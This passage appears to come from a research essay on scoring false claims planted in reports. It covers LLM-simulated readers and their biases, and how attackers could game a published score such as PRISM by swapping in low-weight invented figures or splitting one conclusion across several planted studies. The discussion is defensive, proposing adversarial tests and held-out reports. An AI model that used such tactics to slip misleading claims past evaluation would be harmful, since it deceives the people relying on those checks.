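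Language models are cheaper still, and a researcher could have a thousand simulated board members read every report overnight, but simulated readers can differ greatly from real ones. In the headline study, Jung and An, who work at the company Sigmine, asked a small model which headline it would click. It picked the more popular one 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, picked the more popular headline 72.1% of the time. A simple text classifier trained on past clicks did slightly better, at 74.7%, and the small model reached 86.5% after training on the same records.

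Training on real behaviour would be the natural remedy, but it takes a lot of data. The small model learned from 7,537 sets of headlines. Its accuracy fell to 77.8% with a quarter of them, or 1,884 sets, which is still far more than the 100 reports proposed above. Training also helped less with some other behaviour, such as news clicks, where it only matched a model that had the reader's history.

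Experiments on belief are closer to this problem. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same task as people in a survey experiment on how accurate information seems. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied between models and did not consistently match people's. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies that reached a similar conclusion. They also cite a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

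This pattern limits what simulated readers can contribute. If they usually get the direction of an effect right, they could help show that a false price does more harm than a false founding year. But a weight also specifies the size of the difference, such as a framing claim counting twice as much as a fact, and the models are least reliable at estimating size.

Simulated readers may also favour scores that weight claims by their role in the argument. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists "hyper accuracy" among their known biases, along with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. A model will probably multiply 400 by the price every time, while many people will skip the calculation. It would then react strongly to false premises and ignore asides, which would make role-based weights look better than they are. The test also risks being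 circular if the same model labels the claims, draws the map and plays the reader, because its mistakes would be consistent across all three tasks.

Simulated readers are more useful for preparing the experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to try out a study's questions, and examines their written reasoning for signs that different groups would understand a question differently. In the purifier study, this might reveal that the instructions about overspending are confusing before researchers pay 10,000 people to read them. Researchers who want to use simulated readers for more than preparation should first check that they reproduce known results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) sets up such a test, with ten models and 45 findings from 12 human studies, all with some support from follow-up research. For severity scores, the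 warehouse-fire experiments would be a good addition to this test.

### Corruption aimed at low weights

Attackers can use a published score to learn which false claims it penalises least. A seller who knows that developers choose defences by their PRISM scores could replace slanted statements with invented figures, which have half the weight. If developers use the damage score but test one claim at a time, the seller could plant several studies that support the same conclusion, so that each does little damage when tested alone.

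Developers can produce the same result unintentionally. Bean and colleagues point out that when many people try to improve on one benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit it, even in good faith. A defence tuned to lower PRISM might become very good at removing framing claims but leave the false price in place.

The objection is less damaging if the weights are right, because an attacker who moves to low-weight claims, which do little to change decisions, also does less harm. Gaming works only where a weight is lower than the claim's influence, which is another reason to test the weights on readers. The test has to include people who are trying to exploit the score. Researchers could give them the formula and pay them for each reader they mislead while keeping the score low. Researchers should also write new test reports regularly and keep some secret, following Bean and colleagues'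 advice to hold back part of any benchmark.

Reporting several scores makes gaming harder, because a false claim that one score penalises lightly may do badly on another or trigger the safety warning. A false founding year passes all three checks but is unlikely to change what the board buys. An attacker still has some options, such as crowding out a real trial. PRISM can't detect this, and the damage score registers it only if the evaluator has clean runs for comparison.

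Evaluators could also use the reader experiment to convert each score to a predicted increase in wrong choices, then report the largest prediction. If PRISM predicts an increase of 8 points for the false price and the damage score predicts 20, the report gets 20. Reporting the largest prediction would cause more false alarms. If three scores each wrongly flag 10% of harmless reports, independently of one another, about 27% of harmless reports get at least one flag. That is acceptable for choosing which reports a person should check before a board sees them. For ranking research agents, evaluators would do better to use the single score that best predicted readers' choices on new reports and publish the others beside it.
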